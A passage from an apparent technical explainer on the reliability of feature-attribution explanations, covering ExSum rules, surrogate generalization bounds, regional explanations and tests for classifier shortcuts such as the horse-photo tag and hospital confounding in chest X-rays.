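The 72.6% increase on the glass data was from 1.46 to 2.52 cases per explanation, or about one extra case. On datasets with 13 or more features, most rules covered only the case they explained. Rocha Filho and colleagues also counted artificial cases close to each input, and by this measure Twostep improved 136 of the breast cancer explanations. But the artificial cases differed from the input by at most a thousandth of each feature's range, so the wider rules could still cover no other real patient.

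Rocha Filho and colleagues didn't run the 2023 method, so they measured their gain over it indirectly, using Onestep as a stand-in. They acknowledge that coverage falls as the number of features grows. Both of their methods also start from one minimal set of features, and a different set might produce a rule that covers more people. The guarantee also limits coverage, because it must hold for every permitted combination of values, including combinations that no real person has. A solver can exclude such combinations if someone writes them as constraints, which could widen the ranges without introducing exceptions among real cases.

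## Testing a general claim drawn from a few explanations

Certified boxes and rules show how far one explanation extends. People who read explanations usually want a broader claim, such as "this classifier relies on strongly positive words", and they often infer it from a pattern in a few cases. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, compare this to concluding from one correct prediction that a classifier is accurate. That inference is weak, because a program that guesses between two labels is also right half the time. Test-set statistics can measure accuracy, but Zhou and colleagues knew of no equivalent for claims about how a classifier works, so they developed ExSum, short for "explanation summary".

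### From an impression to a rule

The main example is a version of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, that labels sentences from movie reviews as positive or negative with 95.6% accuracy. In one positive sentence, SHAP gave "memorable" an attribution of 0.48 and "for" an attribution of −0.02, scaled so that the largest attribution in the test set has size 1. A reader might conclude from these values that the classifier gives a lot of weight to strongly positive words and ignores words like "for".

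An ExSum rule makes such a conclusion precise by specifying which words it applies to and what range their attributions should fall in. Here, the rule applies to words with a higher sentiment score in the dataset than "memorable", such as "flawless" and "charming". The range is 0.479 to 1, because the attributions of these words should be at least as high as that of "memorable".

Let $A$ be the set of words the rule applies to, $B$ the range, and $e(U)$ the attribution of a random word $U$ from a random sentence. For a rule with a fixed range, the three measures of quality are essentially

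$$\text{coverage} = \Pr[U \in A], \qquad \text{validity} = \Pr[e(U) \in B \mid U \in A], \qquad \text{sharpness} = 1 - \Pr[e(U) \in B].$$

Coverage here is a share of words, whereas earlier it was a share of inputs. Validity is how often the rule is right about the words it covers. Sharpness is needed because a range wide enough to include every word gives perfect validity.

The rule about "memorable" covers 1.6% of words, and it is almost always wrong:

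| Range | Validity | Share of all words in the range | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.479 to 1 | 3.1% | 0.2% | 99.8% |
| −0.01 to 1 | 90.4% | 71.4% | 28.6% |

The rule is right about 90% of the time only if its range starts slightly below zero, and most words of any kind fall in that range. The impression that stop words (common function words such as "the" and "of") are unimportant is also unreliable, because only 64% of them have an attribution between −0.05 and 0.05.

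The original impression had some basis, since strongly positive words are about 15 times as likely as other words to have an attribution above 0.479. But only one word in 500 scores that high, so "memorable" was an outlier. The longest bar in a bar chart of attributions attracts attention, and it probably belongs to a word whose attribution is unusually high even for words of its kind.

### Reading ten or thirty explanations

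A more careful reader would look at more than one case. Zhou and colleagues simulated readers who inspect 1, 10 or 30 explanations, and checked their conclusions on 1,910 other sentences. They chose the cases either at random or by submodular pick, a method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced together with LIME for people who have time for only a few explanations. It looks for a set of cases $V$ that maximises

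$$c(V) = \sum_j I_j \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{feature } j \text{ appears in the explanation of some case in } V],$$

where $I_j$ is large if feature $j$ has large attributions across the dataset. The program adds one case at a time, always the one that brings in the most importance from features not yet shown. "Submodular" means that each new case adds less as the set grows, which guarantees that this greedy procedure reaches at least 63% of the best possible total.

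The simulated readers drew conclusions in three ways. Some started from a belief. For positive words, they believed that words with above-average sentiment have above-average attributions, and calculated both averages from the cases they saw. For stop words, they started with the range −0.05 to 0.05 and averaged it with the observed range. Others had no starting belief and used the range containing the middle 90% of the attributions they saw. A third group made a separate rule for each word. The table shows the average validity with randomly chosen cases. For comparison, the last column shows how many words of any kind fall in the ranges readers reached after 30 cases.

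| Conclusion | 1 case | 10 cases | 30 cases | Any word, 30 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief about positive words | 63% | 71% | 66% | 44% |
| Belief about stop words | 58% | 56% | 57% | 45% |
| Observed range, positive words | 45% | 75% | 82% | 74% |
| Observed range, stop words | 73% | 84% | 86% | 76% |
| Separate range for each word | 41% | 68% | 78% | 61% |

Conclusions drawn from one case depended heavily on which case it was. For the observed range of positive words, the standard deviation between runs was 32 percentage points. Reading more cases helped the readers who followed the data, but hardly helped those who started from a belief. The observed ranges reached 82% and 86% largely because they became wide, since about three quarters of all words would fall within them anyway.

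Making a rule for each word gives the reader more than 500 rules after 30 cases. Similar words have very different ranges in these rules, which cover only about half the words in new sentences. The rules also overfit. They are right by construction about every word in the cases they came from, but their accuracy drops to 78% on new sentences.

Submodular pick showed the word-by-word readers a wider range of words, which raised their coverage from 41% to 49% with ten cases. But its validity was lower than random choice's in ten of the 15 comparisons, including all six about stop words. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the method selecting for variety, which leaves common words underrepresented. Varied cases are good for discovering a classifier's possible behaviors, but a random sample is better for estimating how often each occurs.

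### Nine rules for one classifier

Zhou and colleagues then wrote a better summary by hand, as a set of rules. They developed the rules on 300 sentences, using software that highlights words no rule covers and tunes the ranges to a target validity of 90%. After about three hours they had nine rules and an order of precedence for words that fit more than one.

| Rule | Share of words | Range of attributions | Validity | Any word in the range |
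|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negations ("not", "nothing") | 1.2% | −1 to 0.002 | 89.5% | 34.9% |
| Strongly negative adjectives | 3.2% | −1 to −0.06 | 91.6% | 16.5% |
| Strongly positive words | 5.1% | 0.01 to 1 | 91.9% | 60.0% |
| Other strongly negative words | 1.2% | −1 to −0.01 | 89.9% | 28.6% |
| Names of people | 2.4% | −0.06 to 0.1 | 90.9% | 71.6% |
| Stop words | 47.5% | −0.07 to 0.12 on average | 90.8% | 76.5% |
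| Words without sentiment | 17.1% | −0.15 to 0.15 | 90.0% | 84.4% |
| Weakly positive words | 15.4% | −0.11 to 1 | 91.2% | 88.7% |
| Weakly negative words | 5.7% | −1 to 0.05 | 91.7% | 68.6% |

On the 1,910 unseen sentences, the nine rules together covered every word and were right 89.4% of the time. A random word's attribution would satisfy them about 75% of the time, so Zhou and colleagues describe their own understanding of the explanations as crude.

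The table supports a version of the original claim. Strongly positive words nearly always have a positive attribution, though often a tiny one, but more than half of all words do too. The pattern for strongly negative adjectives is more informative, and a reader who started from "memorable" might never have looked at them. The rule about weakly positive words adds almost nothing, because 88.7% of all words satisfy it.

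Two rules contradicted the researchers' expectations. In the first few cases they read, the names of actors and directors had positive attributions, but over more cases the attributions were only small. Stop words such as "the" sometimes mattered more than words with strong sentiment, and their attributions leaned positive. SHAP hides words to measure their contribution, and hiding a stop word often leaves an ungrammatical sentence, which this classifier rates more negatively. Part of the apparent importance of "the" may therefore come from how the classifier rates ungrammatical sentences that reviewers rarely write.

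The second classifier was a BERT model that predicts whether two questions mean the same thing, explained with LIME. Zhou and colleagues expected a word that occurs in both questions to have about the same attribution in each. A margin of 0.07 on either side was enough for 90% validity when the classifier predicted "different", but the margin had to be 0.18 when it predicted "same". Words that occurred in only one question had sensible attributions in "different" cases, mostly between −0.35 and 0.01. In "same" cases, no range for these words reached both 90% validity and 10% sharpness.

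Zhou and colleagues suggest that "different" is the classifier's default answer, which small changes to the questions rarely affect, while "same" requires all the parts of both questions to fit together. A reader who studied only "different" cases could therefore have formed a rule that is accurate for those cases but fails for "same" cases. Overall, 11 rules reached a validity of 90.0% on about 40,000 new cases. An automatic summary with a separate range for each word needed more than 2,000 rules, covered 82.3% of words and was correct for 84.4% of those.

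Wide ranges don't prove that a classifier is erratic, because the explanation method may be noisy. In *The Generalizability of Explanations*, Tan (2023) trained a neural network to predict LIME's explanations of handwritten digits from the images. When LIME used only 10 altered copies of each image, the network identified 26% of the quarter of pixels that LIME ranked most important, about the same as chance. With 100 copies, it identified 64%. A word's attribution can also change from one sentence to the next because the word interacts with others, even if the classifier is consistent.

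A valid ExSum rule describes attributions, so any flaws in SHAP or LIME carry over to it. A rule can also be valid overall but fail in the cases that matter most. In Zhou and colleagues' example of a loan model whose decisions should not depend on gender, a low gender attribution for one applicant proves little, and only a check across many applicants could support a claim of fairness. Even if a rule correctly states that gender's attribution is close to zero for 99% of applicants, the bank might still discriminate against the other 1%.

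### Explanations fitted to a limited sample

Overfitting can also affect the explanations. LIME can avoid it by generating more altered copies of the input, since the classifier can be run on any number of them. Other methods, such as MAPLE, fit every local surrogate to the same limited set of real cases, giving more weight to those near the input. A surrogate might then match the classifier on these cases but fail on new ones nearby. Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, worked out when this happens.

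The usual measure, neighborhood fidelity, is the average squared error of a surrogate on points scattered around the input it explains:

$$\text{NF} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim N_x}\bigl[(f(x') - g_x(x'))^2\bigr].$$

Here $D$ is the distribution of real cases, $N_x$ is a distribution of points near $x$, and $g_x$ is the surrogate made for $x$. Li and colleagues swap the two points to get mirrored neighborhood fidelity:

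$$\text{MNF} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim N_x}\bigl[(f(x) - g_{x'}(x))^2\bigr].$$

At the bank, this means taking a real applicant, picking a random point nearby, and using the surrogate made for that point to estimate the applicant's score. The mirrored version therefore tests surrogates only on real cases. Despite the name, both quantities measure error, so lower is better.

The difference can be large. Suppose the score is $x_1 - 10x_1x_2^2$, but $x_2$ is zero for everyone in the data, so each person's score is $x_1$. If LIME-style copies let $x_2$ vary with a variance of 1, the best linear surrogate has a slope of −9 for $x_1$, while a surrogate that minimises the mirrored error has the correct slope of 1. But if a third feature, $x_3$, always equals $x_1$, then $x_1$, $x_3$ and $-x_1 + 2x_3$ are all perfect surrogates by the mirrored measure, even though the classifier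 never uses $x_3$.

Li and colleagues proved that, with high probability over the choice of the $m$ sample cases,

$$\text{MNF on new cases} \;\leq\; \text{MNF on the sample} + O\bigl(\rho\,R\,\ln m\bigr).$$

$R$ is the Rademacher complexity of the surrogates, which measures how well they can fit random labels. For linear surrogates it typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$. The other factor, $\rho$, measures how little the neighborhoods of the sample cases overlap. It is 1 if they all coincide and $\sqrt{m}$ if none overlap, which makes the bound useless.

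In a simplified setting where every neighborhood covers the same share $q$ of the data, $\rho$ equals $1/\sqrt{q}$. Apart from the logarithm, the penalty is then proportional to $1/\sqrt{qm}$, where $qm$ is the number of sample cases in each neighborhood. With 1,000 applicants, $1/\sqrt{qm}$ is 0.07 if each neighborhood covers 20% of them and 0.32 if each covers 1%. Smaller neighborhoods make it easier for a linear surrogate to fit the sample, but they provide less evidence that the fit will hold beyond the sample.

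Experiments with neural networks on several small tabular datasets were consistent with this. Li and colleagues fitted the surrogates to half of the test data and checked them on the other half. As they widened the neighborhoods, the error on the first half rose steadily. The gap between the two errors shrank on most datasets, and over some range of widths the error on the second half fell. The narrowest neighborhood was therefore not the best for predicting the classifier's decisions on new people.

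At some widths, $\rho$ grew only as about $m^{0.2}$ and the error did not rise sharply. At that rate, halving the penalty takes about ten times as many cases, compared with four times if the neighborhoods coincide.

The theorem concerns the average over all explanations, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular applicant's explanation. It also holds only if the classifier and the neighborhoods were fixed using other data. Existing methods such as MAPLE don't minimise the mirrored error directly, so the bound for them depends on whatever mirrored error they achieve. For images and other inputs with many dimensions, practical neighborhoods barely overlap and the bound is uninformative.

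### Explaining a group of similar cases

RoBERTa and BERT are small and old by 2026 standards, so the 2022 percentages describe only those two classifiers. More recent research has looked for ways to automatically find groups of cases that share an explanation, without hand-written rules. These regional explanations fall between explaining one case and summarizing all of them.

Amoukou and Brunel motivate their version with a classifier that switches between two formulas:

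$$f = \begin{cases} x_1 + x_2 & \text{if } x_6 \leq 0,\\ x_3 + x_4 & \text{if } x_6 > 0.\end{cases}$$

A bank might similarly use different formulas for new and existing customers. Suppose all features are independent and evenly spread between −1 and 1, and an input has $x_6$ below zero, $x_1 = 0.2$ and $x_3 = 0.9$. Its score doesn't depend on $x_3$. But SHAP also averages over cases where $x_6$ is unknown, and in half of those the other formula applies. SHAP therefore attributes $\tfrac{3}{4}x_1 = 0.15$ to $x_1$ and $\tfrac{1}{4}x_3 = 0.225$ to $x_3$, so the unused feature gets the larger attribution.

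The attribution correctly describes how the score differs from the average, but it misleads someone who wants to know which features matter for inputs like this one. When features are independent, SHAP gives zero to a feature the classifier never uses, as Amoukou and Brunel's own formula shows, though they sometimes write as if SHAP could credit features that have no influence at all. They report that LIME also struggles with such a classifier.

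Their alternative, R-LOCO, measures importance by leaving features out:

1. Fit one model with all features, and one more for each feature with that feature left out.
2. For every case, record how much worse the prediction becomes without each feature.
3. Group the cases for which these lists of losses are similar.
4. Average the losses within each group, and use the averages as the explanation for every member.

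The program assigns a new case to the nearest group. It needs only a table of inputs and outputs, so an auditor without access to the classifier could use the program. In the example, if the grouping is perfect, $x_1$ and $x_2$ each get an importance of 1/3 when $x_6$ is below zero, and $x_3$ and $x_4$ get zero. But every case in a group gets the same importances, whether its $x_1$ is 0.2 or 0.9.

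Amoukou and Brunel tested this on three artificial classifiers that switch between formulas. If a formula used two features, for example, they checked how many of those two were among the two ranked highest, leaving out the feature that controls the switch. The table shows the average share of features correctly identified over 50 runs.

| Method | Linear formulas | Curved formulas | Formulas with interactions |
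|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO with the true groups | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| One global ranking for all cases | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| SHAP | 41% | 30% | 44% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |

The comparison probably exaggerates SHAP's weakness. With the attributions of $\tfrac{3}{4}x_1$ and $\tfrac{1}{4}x_3$ derived above, exact SHAP values would rank the right features highest about 80% of the time for the linear formulas. The reported 41% is close to random guessing, so something besides the averaging must have lowered the score. The test classifiers also consist of cleanly separated regions, which is the structure R-LOCO is designed to find.

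The gap between R-LOCO and the version with the true groups shows that finding the groups is the hard part. The error in an explanation grows in proportion to the share of group members that belong elsewhere. R-LOCO can also miss a distinction because squared losses have no sign. For the product $x_1x_2$, the inputs (0.5, 0.8) and (0.5, −0.8) have identical losses, so the method would group them even though raising $x_1$ has opposite effects on their scores. Amoukou and Brunel describe a similar failure and suggest adding the direction of each change to the lists.

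R-LOCO was also tested on two real datasets, on diabetes and Californian house prices, where the correct ranking of features is unknown. The features that each method ranked highest were set to zero to measure how much the predictions worsened. On the diabetes data, zeroing R-LOCO's choices worsened predictions the most, and grouping cases by their SHAP values worked no better than using SHAP directly. On the housing data, R-LOCO's choices had the largest effect for the top three features, after which an earlier regional method was slightly ahead.

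That earlier method looks for regions where different explanation methods agree. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) generalizes it by dividing the inputs into regions that minimize the influence of interactions and dependencies between features, the main reasons explanation methods disagree.

### Explanations that recur across images

Averaging pixel attributions over a group of photographs makes little sense, because the same pixel can show a deer in one and a tree in another. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) use concepts such as "forest" or "harbour" instead of pixels. They use CLIP, a model that links images to text, to locate each concept in the classifier's internal representation, then erase it to see whether the label changes. An abductive explanation is a minimal set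 of concepts that preserves the label when all the others are erased, and a contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the label.

One image can have hundreds of such explanations, so the researchers ask which of them recur. They collect images that the classifier treats alike, such as all the deer it recognises correctly or all the trucks it mislabels, and split them at random into two sets. They then list the $K$ most frequent explanations in each set and calculate

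$$\text{Generalizability@}K = \frac{\text{number of explanations on both lists}}{\text{number of explanations on either list}}.$$

This is a strict measure. If two lists of five have four explanations in common, the result is 4/6, or 67%. Two explanations also count as different if they differ by a single concept.

Canizales and colleagues tested three types of image classifier on photographs and satellite images. The most frequent explanations were stable between the two sets in most cases. In most of the collections, ten or fewer explanations covered every image, and explanations with one or two concepts applied to more images than longer ones. When the researchers mixed different collections, the share of images that each explanation covered dropped considerably, so the recurring explanations weren't just ones that fit any image.

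But an explanation can apply to many images without making sense. "Fairy" and "coal" were among the five most widely applicable explanations for satellite images of annual crops. These may reflect a quirk of the classifier or a poor match between its representation and CLIP's.

The claim that a set of concepts is sufficient is also weaker than it sounds, because the program saves time by erasing all other concepts at once and assuming that restoring some of them would not change the label. When the researchers restored up to ten at random, the label stayed the same in 53% to 99% of checks, depending on the collection. Both sets of images come from the same dataset, so stability between them is evidence only about more images of that kind.

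### How readers generalize

Most people who see an explanation will never write a rule or split a dataset, so it matters what they infer unaided. According to *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022), people assume that an AI system reasons as they do. They compare its explanation with the one they would have given, and expect the system to share their views more when the two are more similar. If this is right, "memorable" is persuasive because readers would have highlighted it too. Relying on their own beliefs in this way can keep people from learning much from further explanations. The conclusions of the simulated readers who started from a belief hardly improved between 10 and 30 cases.

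People also overestimate what they have learned. In the preliminary results of *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021), participants who saw Shapley explanations thought they could generalize better than they did when tested. They also wrongly believed that the explanations showed them how to get a different outcome. Participants who could see how the algorithm worked generalized much better. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), 200 people judged statements about four kinds of explanation, including feature importance and counterfactuals. All the explanations were faithful to the model, but people inferred things that the explanations left unspecified, and those who did so were overconfident.

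The choice of examples can help people predict a model's behavior from explanations. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) tested how well people shown LIME or SHAP explanations could predict the model's behavior on cases without explanations. People found SHAP harder to understand for cases near the boundary between two decisions. Their predictions improved significantly, especially with LIME, when the examples included cases the model had got wrong and cases altered in ways that changed its decision.

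## Testing whether a classifier relies on a shortcut

People often look for shortcuts with a heatmap, which displays an image's attributions as colours. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general, such as a hospital's mark on an X-ray. People conclude that the classifier uses the mark if the heatmap highlights it and ignores the mark otherwise, although Bilodeau and colleagues proved that an attribution near zero doesn't guarantee that a classifier ignores a feature. Both conclusions are predictions about what the classifier would do if the mark were added to other images or removed from this one, so researchers can test them by making those edits.

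### The tag on the horse photographs

The best-known example comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs for comparing image classifiers. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two classifiers that were about equally good at finding horses in these photographs. One was a neural network first trained on a much larger collection. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarizes small patches of an image and passes the summary to a linear model.

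Researchers compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier using heatmaps made by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a classifier's score backwards through it until each pixel has a share. For one photograph, the neural network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider. The Fisher vector classifier's heatmap highlighted the bottom left corner, which contained a small tag naming the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had similar tags, which nobody had noticed for almost a decade. Test accuracy couldn't expose the problem because the test photographs had the same tags.

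When Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognized the horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier detected a horse. These edits are better evidence than the heatmap because they show that the decision depends on the tag.

To find out whether the tag mattered for horse photographs in general, they developed a method called spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy):

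1. Make a heatmap for every image in the class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Group similar heatmaps using spectral clustering, which calculates the eigenvalues of a matrix of their similarities.
4. Look for a large gap between successive eigenvalues, which indicates clearly separated groups, and have a person inspect those groups.

For the Fisher vector classifier, the horse heatmaps fell into four groups. One highlighted horses and riders, and another highlighted hurdles and other parts of the riding scene. The other two highlighted the tag, one in portrait photographs and one in landscape. So the odd heatmap was one of many, and the researchers could make a claim about a whole class of photographs. The split between portrait and landscape also suggests a weakness of the method. It compares where the highlights are, so it could miss a shortcut that appears in a different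 place in every image.

SpRAy also found that the neural network had learned to treat strips of plain blue at the edges of an image as a sign of an aeroplane. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs by repeating their border pixels, which usually produced these strips in photographs of aeroplanes. People had looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing the shortcut, but SpRAy's clustering revealed an unusual group. The researchers then changed the padding, which strongly affected the network's output.

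### Heatmaps of models with a known shortcut

These successes don't show how often heatmaps miss a shortcut or highlight a harmless mark. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) measures this using classifiers trained with and without planted shortcuts. The classifiers estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays, or identified dog breeds. To plant a shortcut, the researchers added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training images of a single class.

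A classifier might not use a shortcut even if the training data contain one. Adebayo and colleagues therefore took images without the mark that the classifier had not assigned to the marked class $j$, added the mark, and counted how many moved into that class:

$$S = \Pr\bigl[f(x^{+}) = j \mid f(x) \neq j\bigr],$$

where $x^{+}$ is the image $x$ with the mark added. They called a model "spurious" if this score was above 0.85 for one of the marks, and "normal" if it was below 0.1 for every mark and class.

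They then compared heatmaps using a measure of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images. As a rough guide, they treat 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. There were three comparisons:

- **Known shortcut:** the spurious model's heatmap for a marked image, compared with an ideal heatmap that highlights only the mark. A high score is good.
- **Unknown shortcut:** the two models' heatmaps for an image without the mark. A high score means that the spurious model looks normal.
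- **False alarm:** the two models' heatmaps for a marked image. A high score means that the normal model looks spurious.

The table shows the results for bone age. Guided backpropagation is a version of the gradient that discards negative signals as it passes back through the network.

| Method | Tag: known | Tag: unknown | Tag: false alarm | Blur: known | Blur: unknown | Blur: false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
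| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

All four methods highlighted the tag fairly well when the model used it, but they largely missed the blur. The size of the gap is uncertain because the paper's appendix also gives scores of 0.49 to 0.92 for what seems to be the same comparison with blur, without explaining the difference.

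The false alarms are a bigger problem for anyone who sees a highlighted tag. Even the normal model's heatmaps scored between 0.46 and 0.61 for similarity to the ideal heatmap for a model that relies on the tag. Guided backpropagation was the best at finding the tag but also the most prone to false alarms.

The scores for unknown shortcuts are harder to interpret. Three of the methods scored below 0.4 for the tag, so the spurious model's heatmaps looked different from the normal model's. But an engineer usually has only one model, and an image without a tag wouldn't make them think of tags. Two normal models might also produce different heatmaps if they were trained from different random starting weights. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods don't reliably reveal a shortcut the user doesn't already suspect.

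They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. People who knew nothing about possible shortcuts gave the spurious model a median of 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three types of explanation, so the explanations made them more hesitant but not enough to reject the model.

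For other participants, who knew which shortcuts to look for, the median was still 3 with SmoothGrad heatmaps but fell to 2 with TCAV. TCAV measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept the user chooses, such as "hospital tag". It can only test concepts that somebody has thought of, and it failed to detect the blur even when the researchers tested for it.

In response, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to compare explanation methods and argues that some may detect unknown shortcuts effectively.

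### Marks that stand out

A visible mark may attract attribution just because it is visible. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues tested this in *Feature salience* (2026), using a translucent watermark and 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. They trained neural networks on three versions of the data. In the first, the watermark was on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, which made it informative. In the second, it was on half of each, and in the third it was absent.

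The table shows how well the networks distinguished dogs from cats, measured by the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a random dog gets a higher "dog" score than a random cat, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Watermark in training | Tested with informative watermark | Tested with uninformative watermark | Tested without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
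| Uninformative | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| Absent | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

Networks trained with the informative watermark did much worse when it stopped being informative, so they had learned a shortcut that the other networks had not. If attribution revealed shortcuts, the watermark should have received much more attribution in these networks than in the others.

But pixels in the watermarked area received about twice the image's average attribution in all three groups. When the watermark was missing from the test image, the same area received about the average. Depending on the method, the presence of the watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's attribution. Whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training explained only 2% to 3%. The watermark received the most attribution in networks trained without watermarks. The heatmaps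 also resembled the output of a simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the classifier.

Clark and colleagues then reversed the encoding of the images, so that dark pixels had high values and bright pixels had low ones. The networks were as accurate as before, but the watermark now reduced the area's attribution under Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP. This is probably because these methods multiply a pixel's influence by its value or its distance from a reference value. A pixel with a value close to zero then gets little attribution, however much the classifier relies on it.

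They found a similar pattern when they changed the brightness of whole images in a task with 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles. In the informative version, they darkened half the animals and brightened half the vehicles. Networks trained on these images had an AUC of 0.968 on similar images but only 0.643 when brightness was unrelated to the class. Four of the five methods gave lightness a larger share of the attribution in brighter test images and a smaller share in darker ones, regardless of the training data. Deconvolution's attributions responded to the changes only when brightness had been informative in training.

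These results are strong evidence against inferring a shortcut from a highlighted mark, but they don't prove that the heatmaps were unfaithful. A mark can affect a classifier's score without being informative about the class. The networks trained without watermarks did worse when watermarks appeared, with an AUC of 0.847 instead of 0.898 in the most misleading test, so the watermark affected some of their scores. A heatmap that highlights the watermark could correctly show what affected the score for that image and still mislead someone looking for shortcuts.

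The researchers studied one type of network, used the methods' default settings and ignored the signs of the attributions. Prominent marks also don't always receive high attribution. In the horse example, the neural network's heatmap focused on the horse and rider. Clark and colleagues want researchers to re-examine earlier successes, including the horse tag example. The claim about the Fisher vector classifier still holds because removing and adding the tag changed the classifier's decisions.

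### Datasets that leave the classifier no choice

Researchers need to know which features a classifier uses before they can mark a heatmap as right or wrong. Adding a watermark to every image in one class doesn't ensure that the classifier uses the watermark, because it might still rely on the objects in the pictures. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) found this problem in an earlier test where the background revealed whether an image showed a dog or a bird. A network trained on those images could classify them accurately from the animal alone or from the background alone.

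Their solution was to scramble the labels before adding the mark. In a task with two classes, they kept each label with probability $r$ and otherwise switched it. A classifier that uses only the original features then has an expected accuracy of at most

$$p^* = \max(r,\, 1-r).$$

With $r = 0.5$, the labels are as random as coin tosses, and the original image contains no information about them. Zhou and colleagues then altered every image with the new label "positive", for example by adding a watermark. Any classifier that is much more than 50% accurate must be using the alteration. The probability of reaching 95% accuracy by luck on 200 test images is about $10^{-44}$.

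They applied this to photographs of birds, using five alterations: a watermark, blurring, pixel noise, and changes in brightness or hue. Of the 100 networks they trained, 70 were more than 95% accurate. For those networks, nearly all the attribution should have been in the altered part of the image, but none of the five methods consistently put it there. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution in regions that filled 40% of the image. Random attribution would have averaged 40%.

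This is a demanding test, because faint attributions spread over thousands of irrelevant pixels can add up to a large share of the total. A person might still notice a watermark that was the brightest spot on the map. But the methods weren't consistently better at finding alterations that were more visible, except for SHAP with watermarks.

They also found that heatmaps are worse at showing that something is missing. In this task, a classifier can call an image "negative" because it has no watermark. The correct explanation would highlight the place where the watermark would have been, but the methods often failed to do so.

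Explanations of text classifiers had similar problems. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. A network learned to classify the reviews with over 97% accuracy, which it could do only by using the articles. People sometimes interpret attention weights as attributions, but the articles received only 8.6% of the network's total attention weight, slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

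Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before explaining a real model. Developers would train a model that has to use a known feature, then check that their explanation method highlights it. If it doesn't, they have good reason not to trust the method with that kind of feature. Passing is weaker evidence that the method will find the real model's shortcut, which may be a different kind of feature.

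### Changing the mark and counting decisions

Someone who suspects a particular mark can test the classifier directly:

1. State the claim precisely, for example "a hospital's token makes this classifier more likely to diagnose pneumonia".
2. Choose many images at random from those the claim covers. Add the mark to images that lack it, remove it from images that have it, and swap marks between classes.
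3. Record how often the decision changes, and in which direction, as well as the change in the score.
4. Make equally large edits elsewhere in the same images, to find out how much of the effect comes from editing.
5. Repeat the test on a control model trained on data where the mark is equally common in every class.

The control model is important because a new mark can disturb a classifier that never learned a shortcut, as happened with the networks trained without watermarks. Suppose adding a token changes 300 of the classifier's 1,000 decisions from "healthy" to "pneumonia", but only 20 of the control model's. The difference of 28 percentage points is a reasonable estimate of the learned shortcut's effect. If the token changed 300 decisions in both models, it would still be a problem, but the association in the training data would probably not be the cause.

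A negative result needs a large enough sample. As with the guarantee boxes, if the mark changes none of the decisions on 459 random images, we can conclude with 99% confidence that it changes less than 1% of decisions overall. A single heatmap that doesn't highlight the mark can't establish such a limit.

Removing a mark can also fail to reveal a shortcut if the classifier can use another cue instead. Suppose either a tag or a hurdle is enough for the classifier to answer "horse". If a photograph contains both, removing only one doesn't change the answer. The tester would have to remove both, or add the tag to an image with neither.

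### Chest X-rays at other hospitals

Medical images show why both the edits and the control model are useful. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. A neural network trained on data from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two sources, but 0.815 on those from Indiana.

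Pneumonia appeared in the labels of 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH's. Ranking patients by hospital alone would have achieved an AUC of 0.861. The network performed much worse within each source, where knowing the hospital could not help, with an AUC of 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. Another network identified which of these two sources an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time.

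To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, Zech and colleagues created five training sets with the same overall rate, but varied the rate at each source from set to set. The model trained on the balanced set is the control.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC, same two sources | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
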